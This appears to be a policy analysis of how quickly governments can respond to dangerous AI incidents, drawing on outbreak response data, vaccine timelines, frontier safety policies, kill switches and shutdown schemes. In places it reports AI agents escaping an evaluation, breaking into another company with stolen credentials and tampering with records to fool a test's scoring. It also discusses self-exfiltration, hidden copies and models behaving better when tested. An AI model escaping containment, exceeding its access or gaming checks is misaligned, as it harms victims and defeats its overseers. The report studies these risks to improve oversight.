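An emergency line mainly shortens the time it takes to notify another government. In the invented example, the well-prepared government needed 12 days in total. If the dangerous system were in another country and contacting the right officials there through an embassy took three days, the total would rise to 15 days and the government would miss a two-week window. With a line that reaches them within an hour, the total would stay at about 12 days.

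That time saving disappears if the other government is unprepared. If its officials need four days to check the claim and find a legal power to act, the total is 16 days even if the line works perfectly. The success of a shutdown request depends on the other country's capacities, which preparation at home cannot improve.

A line may also help to establish the cause of an incident. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, and Chinese investigators had noticed by 13 July, Beijing could have asked that day whether the attack was American. US officials wouldn't have known, but they could have asked the handful of frontier developers to search their records. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack about a day after it began investigating the alert of 19 July, so a question on 13 July might have produced an answer by 14 July, six days sooner. This assumes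 OpenAI would have searched as thoroughly for a foreign government as it did for itself.

The line would do little for detection or for carrying out orders at home. It could even lengthen deliberation if ministers feel they must wait for a reply. A government can avoid this by deciding beforehand how many hours it will wait.

### Why a rival may doubt a warning

Specialists in both countries worry that one side will mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two governments have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, contains a similar warning that a distrustful government could easily read an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation.

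A denial sent over the line helps only if a guilty government would be less likely to send it. Let p be the chance, before any message, that the attack was deliberate. Let f be the chance that a deliberate attacker would send such a message, and h the chance that an innocent government would. After the message, the chance that the attack was deliberate is

p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × h).

Suppose an accident and a deliberate attack seem equally likely at first (p = 50%), and a government would deny intent 80% of the time after an accident (h = 80%). If the victim has already complained, a deliberate attacker would deny intent just as often (f = 80%), so the chance of a deliberate attack stays at 50%. But few attackers would alert a victim who hasn't noticed anything yet, because the victim could then stop the attack. If f is 5% for such an early warning, the chance of a deliberate attack falls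 to about 6%. A government is therefore more likely to be believed if it calls before the other side finds out.

The same reasoning makes silence look suspicious. With these numbers, a victim that discovers the attack without a warning would put the chance that it was deliberate at about 83%. That would be a serious mistake if the other government said nothing only because its company hadn't told it. If an innocent government would have known in time to warn in only 10% of cases, the estimate falls to about 51%. A line could make a misunderstanding worse unless each side knows how long news takes to get from a laboratory to a ministry in the other country.

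A request to shut something down is even easier to doubt, because a competitor would be glad to see a rival's best system switched off. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said beating China is what matters most in AI. In the November interview where he praised the military agreement, Bessent also said that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Why a rival may withhold one

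In April 1986 the Soviet Union kept quiet about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within months governments had agreed on a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. The same trigger would be useful for AI, because officials would not have to wait for anyone to be hurt before reporting an incident. But other countries could detect the radiation from Chernobyl, whereas much of the evidence about an AI incident stays in the developer's own records. A government could hide an AI incident for longer, and might reasonably expect never to be caught.

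Governments also have reasons besides embarrassment to withhold a warning. A warning can reveal how capable a secret model is, or which foreign networks a country can see into. Some warnings would also help the recipient carry out attacks. If Washington told Beijing that a particular cipher was weak, Chinese codebreakers would know where to look. Neither side can be expected to share discoveries like this over an incident line, however well the line works.

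An alert about an escaped agent can be much narrower. It could list the addresses the agent attacked, the passwords it stole and the hours when it was active, without describing the model. This fits a suggestion by Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, that cooperation might begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. In July, stolen credentials led OpenAI to its own agents, and a list of those credentials would have been enough for the victim to start replacing them.

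## What disease outbreaks show about time saved

Serious AI incidents are too rare to show how much time preparation saves. Health ministries have far more experience, because outbreaks are frequent and officials can date each step of the response afterwards. Many ministries now compare those dates with a common target called 7-1-7, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authority that has to act, and seven days to get a full early response under way.

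### How the target works

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) defines each date. Counting starts when the first patient falls ill if the disease is normally absent from the country, or when cases rise past a set level if it is always present. Detection is the day anyone first records the event in any system, and notification is the day someone reports it to the responsible public health authority. The last seven days end once officials have sent out investigators, assessed the risk, confirmed the cause in a laboratory, begun treating patients and controlling infection in clinics, started countermeasures in affected communities, informed the public, and set up a body to coordinate the work.

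A government can therefore meet the target and still take 15 days. These intervals cover most of the seven steps in an AI response, but they don't show how long officials spent deliberating or checking their legal powers.

Bochner and colleagues tested the target on 41 events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) covers 148 outbreaks in its partner countries. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) assesses the largest set, 1,435 events from an 18-month period in Thailand.

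| Share meeting each target | Five-country pilot | 18 countries | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 62% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 75% | 73% |
| Early response complete within 7 days | 49% | 47% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 28% | 50% |

In the pilot, the median time was 6 days for detection, less than a day for notification and 8 days for the response, although one event went undetected for 157 days. Responders took a first action within a day of notification in 80% of events, but they completed all seven actions within a week in fewer than half.

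Small failures add up when a response has several steps. Officials in Thailand met each of three targets in 73–85% of events but met all three in only half. If failures at different steps are unrelated, three steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed 51% of the time. Under the same assumption, a seven-step response to AI, with each step on time 90% of the time, would be on time throughout in 48% of cases. To reach 90% overall, each step would need to be about 98.5% reliable.

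### Where the delays were

The most common obstacle to detection in the pilot was that health workers didn't suspect the disease, which accounted for 12 of the 41 obstacles officials named. Notification most often failed because whoever noticed the event didn't tell the right authority. The most common cause of slow responses was a lack of money or other resources, followed by late laboratory results and shortages of supplies such as vaccines and protective equipment. Patients also cause delays by waiting to see a doctor. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) identifies this as the most widespread problem, reported in four of the five countries.

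*Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026), a World Health Organization (WHO) study, examined 83 outbreaks in Africa in 2024. The median time was 4 days for detection, less than a day for notification and 3 days from taking a sample to a laboratory result. Officials typically began the response within about a day of notification, so in many outbreaks they must have started before the laboratory confirmed the cause. Doctors can isolate a patient with a fever before they know which virus is responsible, but a government has to know whose a dangerous AI system is before it can shut it down.

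The slowest responses were to diseases that already have vaccines, such as measles. None of the ten outbreaks of these diseases in the pilot met the full target, while six of the eleven outbreaks of haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa did. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* offers a possible explanation. Among 81 outbreaks in Uganda, the best predictors of a fast response were frequent experience with similar outbreaks and whether the disease was a haemorrhagic fever. Officials fear these fevers more and have prepared for them.

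These figures probably overstate the countries' performance somewhat. In the pilot, ministries chose the events and graded their own work, and several of the researchers came from Resolve to Save Lives, a nonprofit that promotes the target. Thailand's better results may also partly reflect a different mix of events, since it included every event that met national criteria and had usable dates.

### What added capacity gained

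The clearest measurement of a single capacity comes from Nigeria, where the national disease agency set up a standing fund for outbreak investigations in February 2019. According to *Impact of a Newly Established Revolving Outbreak Investigation Fund on Timeliness* (2022), the median time to respond fell from 6 days to 2. The fund gave investigators quick access to money through a clear approval process, without deciding in advance what they would do. Notification still took a day, because money for investigators doesn't speed up the reporting of outbreaks. The comparison covers 25 outbreaks before the fund and only 8 after it, with no similar country as a control, so the true gain could be smaller.

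The evidence from South Sudan is even weaker. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* (Lako, Thon and colleagues, 2026) reports that median detection time fell from 15 days to 6 after the country adopted the target. The share of outbreaks that met all three targets went from one of two to three of seven, but these are too few outbreaks to show much. Officials kept much better records afterwards.

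Uganda faced a harder test in May 2026, when a traveller from the Democratic Republic of Congo brought in Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola with no licensed vaccine. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) dates the first border crossing to 8 May. On 14 May a community leader alerted the head of the health service. Uganda appointed an incident commander within three hours of confirming the virus, and responders finished the early response actions on 16 May, eight days after the crossing. By 8 July Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, and only five of those people had caught the virus inside the country.

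Kayiwa and colleagues, most of whom work for the health ministry, credit capacities built over nearly 20 years, including emergency operations centres, teams ready to deploy, stored supplies and an 84-bed treatment unit. But Uganda must already have had many of these in 2022, when a related virus spread for about six weeks before anyone detected it. *The geography of waiting* reports that the 2022 outbreak reached 142 confirmed and 22 probable cases, and that 47% of the patients died. Most of the early patients first went to private clinics with poor links to the national surveillance system. In 2026 Uganda heard informally about suspected cases across the border before its own first alert. So the difference between the two outbreaks seems to be due at least as much to information as to trained teams.

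Congo's own record is similar. Think Global Health contrasts two Ebola outbreaks there. In 2018, nobody raised an alert for two months, and the outbreak lasted two years. In August 2022, responders acted within three days, and the outbreak ended with a single confirmed case.

Saved days may not all matter equally. Resolve to Save Lives' *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response and the magnitude* (2025) covers 84 Ugandan outbreaks. Late detection was associated with more cases, more deaths and longer outbreaks, but the time to the first response had no significant link with any of them. Slow notification was even associated with fewer deaths, probably because people report the worst outbreaks fastest. The same pattern could distort the other results, so they don't prove that a slow response is harmless. Like the July break-in, they still support spending on detection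 first.

### The 2020 vaccine

Preparation saved the most time in the early stages of vaccine development, as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows.

| Date (2020) | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January (11 January in China) | Chinese researchers publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settle the vaccine's sequence | 3 |
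| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 66 |
| 27 July | The final-stage trial begins | 199 |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for emergency authorisation | 325 |
| 18 December | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the vaccine | 343 |

The FDA had authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech a week earlier. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* notes that vaccines usually take several years to go through animal and human trials.

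Earlier research made the speed of the first 66 days possible. *Development of mRNA Vaccines* records that companies had already tested mRNA vaccines against influenza and Zika in people. NIH scientists had also learned from work on MERS, a related coronavirus, how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies. The researchers therefore only had to apply a known method to a new sequence.

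Some funders had paid for this kind of speed without knowing which virus it would be needed for. According to *Disease X ver1.0*, before the pandemic CEPI, a coalition that finances vaccines, asked for methods that could go from a new pathogen to doses for a first human trial in 16 weeks. Moderna needed about six weeks, according to *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19*. Such methods are close to a pure capacity, since they shorten the response to almost any virus without committing anyone to a particular vaccine.

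Trials and review took the other 277 days, or 81% of the total. Even if the design had been instant, Moderna's vaccine would have taken nine months to authorise. The final trial enrolled about 30,000 people, and researchers had to wait until enough of them had caught the disease to compare the two groups. The US programme Operation Warp Speed shortened the delays around the trials by paying companies to manufacture doses before the results came in, so that they could ship them as soon as the FDA agreed.

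Legal preparation saved time at the approval stage. A 2004 law had given the FDA a procedure for authorising medical products in an emergency before full approval, and the agency took 18 days to decide on Moderna's application. Pfizer's vaccine received a full licence in August 2021, about eight months after its emergency authorisation. Part of that gap reflects the longer follow-up required for a full licence, so the law saved time partly by letting officials accept less evidence.

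The trials could still rule out a vaccine. A group at the University of Queensland that answered CEPI's call had a vaccine in human trials by July 2020, but abandoned it in December because volunteers were testing falsely positive for HIV.

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the British government used its G7 presidency to launch the 100 Days Mission with CEPI. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks the mission, defines the aim in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* as having safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines approved and ready to scale up within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat.

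If scientists again needed 66 days to reach the first volunteer, they would have 34 days left for all the trials and the review that took 277 days in 2020. Faster design can't close that gap, so researchers would have to do much of the testing before a pandemic, on vaccines against related viruses, and regulators would have to agree in advance how much of that evidence to accept.

Progress has been poor. Health Policy Watch reports that the secretariat's fifth annual review, published in January 2026, found the target out of reach in many areas because investment is falling and a few funders pay most of the cost. IPPS adds that the closure of large American programmes has disrupted development. An IPPS summary (2026) lists conflicting national regulations and difficulty getting patient samples among the obstacles for diagnostic tests. The secretariat is due to close in March 2027, according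 to GloPID-R, a network of research funders.

Scientists identified Bundibugyo virus in 2007, but Uganda still had no licensed vaccine or specific treatment for it when the virus arrived in 2026. WHO experts spent the first weeks of the outbreak ranking candidates.

### The country that ranked first

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic, and the United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100. By the end of 2020 more than 340,000 Americans had died of COVID-19, about two and a half times as many per head as in Canada.

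*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the Global Health Security Index with their deaths up to July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths, the opposite of what would be expected, though the link was weak (a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published comparisons concluded that the index had failed its first real test.

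Part of the explanation is that better-prepared countries record more of their deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* estimates the missing deaths and adjusts for age, since older populations were at greater risk. With these corrections, among countries of similar income, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths 300 days after the first case, with a margin of error from no effect to about 20% fewer. At 100 days, the difference was about 16%. The same comparison using reported deaths showed no benefit.

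The timing of the comparison also matters. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores went with more deaths early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). The link had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* avoids the counting problem by using excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring. Higher scores went with lower excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link faded afterwards and was mostly insignificant among countries at a similar stage of development.

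Preparedness probably helped somewhat in the first year, but much of its apparent benefit is hard to separate from the effects of wealth. An inventory of laboratories and plans is little help in predicting whether leaders will use them, and it also misses practical problems. Bochner and colleagues compared 291 obstacles and aids to a fast response with WHO's checklist of national capacities and found that 40 had no matching item, including whether people trusted the health service.

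### A legal procedure that slowed testing

The American emergency procedure that helped to bring vaccines to the public quickly in December 2020 had delayed testing in February. On 4 February the health secretary activated the FDA's emergency powers over coronavirus tests, and the agency authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day. Hospital laboratories could normally design a test and use it on their own patients without asking the FDA, but during the emergency each laboratory needed an authorisation first.

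This might have done little harm if the CDC's test had worked. Within days, many state laboratories found that one component of the kit gave faulty results, and hospitals with tests of their own couldn't simply use those instead. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories begin testing while their applications were pending. The restriction had lasted 25 days, during which the virus was spreading undetected in the Seattle area.

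The rule wasn't the only cause, since the CDC also limited testing mainly to travellers from China and their contacts for most of the month. But an emergency procedure can speed up testing, as it did in South Korea. The country had created its procedure after an outbreak of MERS in 2015. Officials met test manufacturers in late January 2020 and approved the first commercial test on 4 February, the day the American restriction began.

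The American procedure combined a capacity with a decision made in advance. Declaring an emergency gave officials a faster way to approve tests, but it also automatically closed the route that hospitals normally used. An AI law could easily repeat the mistake by making one government centre the only body allowed to certify that a dangerous model is fixed. If the centre's test failed or its staff were overwhelmed, every model would have to wait. Legislators could write the FDA's later correction into the law from the start by letting other qualified testers begin work as soon as they notify the centre.

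### What carries over to AI

Governments could time AI incidents the way health ministries time outbreaks, but they would first have to agree on when an incident begins. If the July break-in began on 8 July, when OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet, Hugging Face detected it within five days, which met the target, and had told law enforcement by 16 July. If it began on 13 May, when an agent first used a Hugging Face user's credential, OpenAI staff took about 13 days to record a sign of trouble, and the first known report to an authority came about seven weeks after that.

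The outbreak studies also suggest some possible cheap improvements. Health workers who didn't suspect a disease resemble the engineers who looked at the alert of 27 June and let the evaluation continue, so training the people who see the earliest signs could help more than another committee in the capital. A standing budget for investigators would be easy to copy, and a government testing centre may also need one to pay for outside experts and computing time at short notice. Officials should expect the countries and companies that look hardest for AI incidents to report the most, as happened with COVID-19 deaths, so ranking them by reported incidents would penalize good monitoring.

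The biggest difference between disease outbreaks and AI incidents is how much practice governments have had. Thailand recorded about 80 qualifying events a month, and Uganda's speed in 2026 followed repeated outbreaks of similar viruses. No government has handled enough serious AI incidents to know its usual response time, let alone whether a new fund or team has improved it. Near-miss reports and exercises could supply only part of the missing practice.

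A pathogen also doesn't try to evade investigators. It may mutate, but it doesn't tamper with records, as OpenAI's models sometimes did, and epidemiologists can reconstruct the early spread from interviews and genetic sequences. An AI system that covered its tracks well could hide when an incident began, making officials think they had detected it much sooner than they had. Vaccine trials are trustworthy partly because the virus behaves the same way inside a trial as outside it. An AI model might behave better when it recognises a test, so checking a repaired model could take longer than officials would expect from the computing time.

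Stopping an AI system can be far quicker than stopping a disease, which may require developing and testing a vaccine. Anthropic took two models offline on the evening of the June order. But if a model had copied itself elsewhere, responders would have to trace the copies one at a time, as health workers trace contacts, and the copies could multiply much faster than a virus that spreads from person to person.

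## How short a window prepared capacity can handle

Nobody will know beforehand how long a government has to act on a dangerous AI system, so it makes sense to compare response times with windows of several lengths. In the invented example, the unprepared government needed 30 days and the prepared one needed 12, including 7 for deliberation and execution.

Real response times vary, as they did in the outbreak records. The table gives the chance that a response finishes before the window closes, assuming that response times follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.5. Under this assumption, half of all responses take longer than the typical time, and about two thirds take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical time.

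| Window | Unprepared (typically 30 days) | Prepared (12 days) | Deliberation and execution only (7 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 14 days | 6% | 62% | 92% |
| 7 days | under 1% | 14% | 50% |
| 1 day | almost none | almost none | almost none |

In a 90-day window, prepared capacity is helpful but not essential. An unprepared government has time for about three attempts and a prepared one for seven, so the prepared one has more chances to correct a wrong first measure. In the earlier example of a choice between two policies, with officials right 70% of the time, waiting is worth 54 to the unprepared government and 50 to the prepared one, after subtracting 5 for the capacity. The capacity is therefore worthwhile in this example only if it also improves judgement, and raising accuracy from 70% to 75% would be enough.

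With a 14-day window, prepared capacity raises the value of waiting from about 4 to 29, which is only slightly better than the 25 from committing to a policy in advance. With these numbers, waiting beats committing if the window is longer than about 13 days. If officials are right 85% of the time, this threshold falls to about 10 days. If they are right 70% of the time but a missed window means a loss of 70 instead of nothing, it rises to about 18. In each case the threshold is fairly close to the government's typical response time, which the government can estimate from drills.

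The prepared government is too late about six times out of seven in a 7-day window, and it has no realistic chance in a one-day window. Just carrying out the decision took three days. The June export order shows that this step can take less than five hours if the company obeys, but somebody still has to notice the trouble and decide what to do within the same day.

### Deliberating faster

A government can settle some questions before a crisis, such as who decides, how much disruption is acceptable, and which measures ministers should consider first. On acceptable disruption, Gruetzemacher suggests that a government should use a containment measure once the damage from the incident approaches the damage the measure itself would cause. If officials had already estimated the damage from switching off a data centre or a regional network, they would need to estimate only the damage from the incident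 during the crisis.

Preparing for the side effects of a shutdown could also save time. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to hesitate to order a drastic shutdown unless they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand it. More resilient supplies would therefore make a shutdown easier to order and less harmful.

If this work halved the four days of deliberation, the prepared government would typically need 10 days. Its chance of success would rise from 62% to 75% in a 14-day window and from 14% to 24% in a 7-day one. The objection is that the people who ranked the options will never have seen the incident. A minister woken at night will probably choose the first measure on the list unless somebody argues against it, so the ranking settles part of the decision even if its writers didn't intend it to.

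AI advisers might save more time. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could build a track record on forecasts that people can check later. Officials might then trust them on questions that nobody can check in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to build and test these tools before an intelligence explosion, and to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use them. In a crisis, such an adviser could read all the logs within an hour, draft several options and look for flaws in each.

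But the reliability of AI may itself be in doubt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being good at deception and hiding evidence. It recommends very high standards of proof at that point, including careful study of whether AI has tampered with key evidence. The official's adviser might be the model under suspicion, or one that it helped train.

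A government could consult models from two developers, or a model older than the suspect one, but models trained in similar ways may share faults. Checking the advice also takes time. If an AI adviser cut deliberation from four days to one but officials spent a day and a half checking its work, the government would save only a day and a half. AI advice is a safer way to save time when the danger comes from human misuse, because the model then has no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

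### If-then commitments in companies

An if-then commitment replaces deliberation altogether. In the general form Holden Karnofsky gave the idea in 2024, certain safeguards must be in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. Companies write such commitments into frontier safety policies, which name the dangerous abilities, promise tests to detect them, set out the safeguards for each, and include plans for emergencies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies had one by December 2025. Eight of the twenty companies that had promised a policy at a summit in Seoul had not published one.

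The best case for these policies is that the response can come before the incident. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections when it launched Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous threshold. The company had planned those protections months earlier, so nobody had to design them under pressure. If officials had first learned of such an ability from an attack, they would have had to mount the whole response afterward.

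But somebody still has to judge whether the condition has been met. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, with automation plausibly the main cause. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is about twofold, but the range of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide to show whether the company has crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already admitted that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that an earlier version of the threshold had been crossed.

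Tests also follow a schedule. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that one round of tests had finished three days late, and it lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That may well have improved the tests, but on a six-month schedule the chance that a test falls due within a given two-week window is only about 8%.

A company can also rewrite its commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Some of its commitments now apply only when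 it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. An update in April made clear that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but pausing is now an option rather than a decision made in advance.

This reasoning is plausible, but acting on it removes the commitment's main advantage. A company that is free to choose whether to pause has to deliberate while its rivals catch up. Zhang and colleagues report another worry from METR's policy director, that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm. Law could make commitments last longer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though each company writes its own. Legislators could add a notice period, so that a company would have to wait, say, 90 days before weakening a threshold.

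### The proposal for China

China's emergency law divides disaster management into four phases: preventing and preparing, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues propose using frontier safety policies for the first two. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public already have to register their models and pass a security assessment. The current standard covers 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights. Under the proposal, each company would also have to name several dangerous abilities beyond those of its current model, with safeguards for each, and test for catastrophic risks before release.

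Zhang and colleagues argue that thresholds set in advance would trigger planned measures automatically, "avoiding the chaos of formulating responses during a crisis". The proposal has an advantage over a voluntary policy because the state already controls registration and could refuse a model whose developer had not prepared. There is a precedent in a February 2024 draft of the security standard, which told companies to pay attention to long-term risks such as AI that replicates itself or helps with biological weapons.

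The proposal would do little once an emergency had begun. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and they accept that thresholds work poorly against unforeseen dangers. Registration also applies to public services, so a company could use a model internally without putting it through the tests. The evidence from companies so far is thin. In a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published their risk evaluation results.

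### Automatic halts and authorised steps

Gruetzemacher's scheme covers the emergency itself. It uses automatic circuit-breakers for accidents and authorised escalation against a hostile system, and it sorts its measures into three classes of severity.

| Class | Accident: circuit-breakers | Hostile system: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches and limits on what AI may do without a person | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
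| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
| 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

A circuit-breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails. As in nuclear strategy, each step of escalation needs authorisation at a higher level. Responders keep every step in force until they have verified that the threat is gone, because a contained system might have hidden dormant copies of itself on ordinary people's devices.

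The case for automation depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a halt costs C whether or not the alarm is real, and averts harm H if it is. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, halting is worthwhile when

p > C / H.

If stopping one evaluation does 1 unit of harm and an escape would do 1,000, a company should halt the evaluation even when the chance of a real escape is just 0.1%. If shutting down a national power grid does 500 units of harm, officials should be at least 50% sure the escape is real before they do it. A machine can reasonably make the decision to stop an evaluation alone. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, but allows an exception with extreme thresholds in case AI has already damaged people's ability to respond.

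The scheme's weakness is that it applies its slowest procedure to what may be the fastest danger. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a brief phase in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that responders can identify. If this phase lasted a day, officials who needed approval at several levels would miss it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the scheme also leaves open how responders would tell an accident from a hostile act. OpenAI's agents in July would have been hard to classify because they tampered with records, but did so mainly to fool a test's scoring.

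One solution is to make the Class 0 measures automatic in both cases. They affect at most a single data centre, so responders don't need to know which kind of incident they face before isolating a system. People would still authorise Class 1 and Class 2 measures. An adversary that knew a trigger might stay just below it, so companies would have to keep some triggers secret and change them often.

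### Halting first and deciding later

A holding measure is a temporary, reversible step that stops the situation from getting worse while officials think. For example, a duty officer might have the power to suspend a model for seven days. The prepared government took 5 days to detect an incident, find its cause, gather people and confirm its authority. If a halt then took one day to carry out, it would be in force after 6 days, and officials could deliberate during it. This would raise the chance of acting within a 7-day window from 14% to 62%.

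Officials need less certainty to order a halt than to choose a policy. In the earlier example, they had to know whether the danger came from misuse or from a system that its developer couldn't control. A halt helps in either case, so a mistaken diagnosis does less harm.

Companies and governments already use such measures. Zhang and colleagues mention that Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024 after a problem with the results. In March 2026, Chinese regulators restricted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in state-owned firms and government agencies over data security concerns. A government can restrict its own offices much more easily than a foreign company's data centre.

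The main objection is that a halt may be incomplete and may become permanent. The June export order left American staff free to use the two models internally, and it lasted 18 days. A halt can also end too early, as it did in July when OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after taking a compromised server offline. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, so that operators don't have to choose between a full shutdown and normal service.

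Every false alarm also makes the next halt harder to order. If customers lost a service to false alarms five times in a year, ministers would come under pressure to take the power away from the duty officer. A holding power therefore works best if it is narrow and officials publish their reasons soon after using it.

### Lengthening the window

A government could also try to slow AI development so that the window lasts longer. If the window depends on the pace of AI research, halving that pace doubles the window. Going from 7 days to 14 raises the prepared government's chance of success from 14% to 62%, the same gain as halving the time each step of its response takes. Slower research would not help against an agent that has already escaped.

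Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) makes the fullest case for slowing down. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. If the safety research for a developer's next system takes longer than competition allows, somebody has to slow down. Carlsmith particularly wants governments to start "building the brakes" now, so that they can slow development later if the evidence calls for it. Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty against frontier development and a moratorium on data centres, but they should appreciate the option value of brakes that nobody has yet applied.

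The simplest way to lengthen the window is for a company that is ahead to use its lead for safety work. A three-month lead could extend a one-week window to more than three months, but the company can't gain more time than its lead provides. Regulation could slow all the companies in one country, while restraint is hardest to achieve between rival countries. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though still fairly pessimistic overall.

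Carlsmith thinks that whether such rivals are bound to race depends on the risks. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose a world led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival 0.4, one where neither rushed 0.7, and extinction 0 (these four values are invented). If the rival holds back, your country gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 by holding back too and only 0.5 by rushing. If the rival rushes, winning the race is worth 0.5 and letting the rival win is worth 0.16. Each country should therefore do what it expects the other to do. The two could agree to hold back, but the agreement could fail if either government doesn't believe in the danger.

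Secret research limits how long a slowdown can last. Governments can monitor large data centres and the few companies that make advanced chips much more easily than they can monitor ideas. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every 8 months. A project with a share s of the leader's computing power would then catch up with a paused leader after

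8 × log₂(1/s) months.

With a tenth of the computing power, this comes to a little over two years, and with a hundredth, about four and a half. A pause might slow the improvement of algorithms, while automated research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that pauses of a few years might work but is much more doubtful about pauses lasting decades.

International restraint has other drawbacks. An inspector checking whether a new system is safe may need to see its developer's secrets, and governments will worry that the inspector works for a rival. Strong enforcement could concentrate power in one country or project, and democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. Delay also postpones the benefits of safe AI. Carlsmith puts the background risk of death at 0.75% a year for an average person, and the risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends civilisation's prospects at 0.1% a year.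 On that basis, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. That seems achievable for the first few years, but less so once the easiest safety work is done.

Slowing the takeoff will rarely make up for a government's late start. Rivals take far longer than two weeks to reach an agreement, so governments facing a two-week window would need monitoring, legal powers and some idea of when to use them before it opened.

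### Where capacity becomes decision

Most of these additions settle something in advance. The next table shows the results of adding each one separately to the prepared government, with the same assumptions about variation as before.

| Addition | Typical response | In time for 14 days | In time for 7 days | What it settles in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 days | 62% | 14% | Nothing about the response |
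| Ranked options | 10 days | 75% | 24% | Which measure ministers consider first |
| If-then rule | 8 days | 87% | 39% | The trigger and the measure |
| Halt ordered by a duty officer | 6 days | 95% | 62% | The first step, but not the policy |
| Automatic halt on detection | 3 days | over 99% | 95% | The trigger and the first step |

None of these additions is enough for a one-day window, because detecting the trouble and finding its cause still takes three days. If monitoring and an automatic halt together typically took 12 hours, the chance of acting within a day would be about 92%. Only the company running the system could monitor and halt it that quickly, so a government would have to require the halt in advance and check that it worked.

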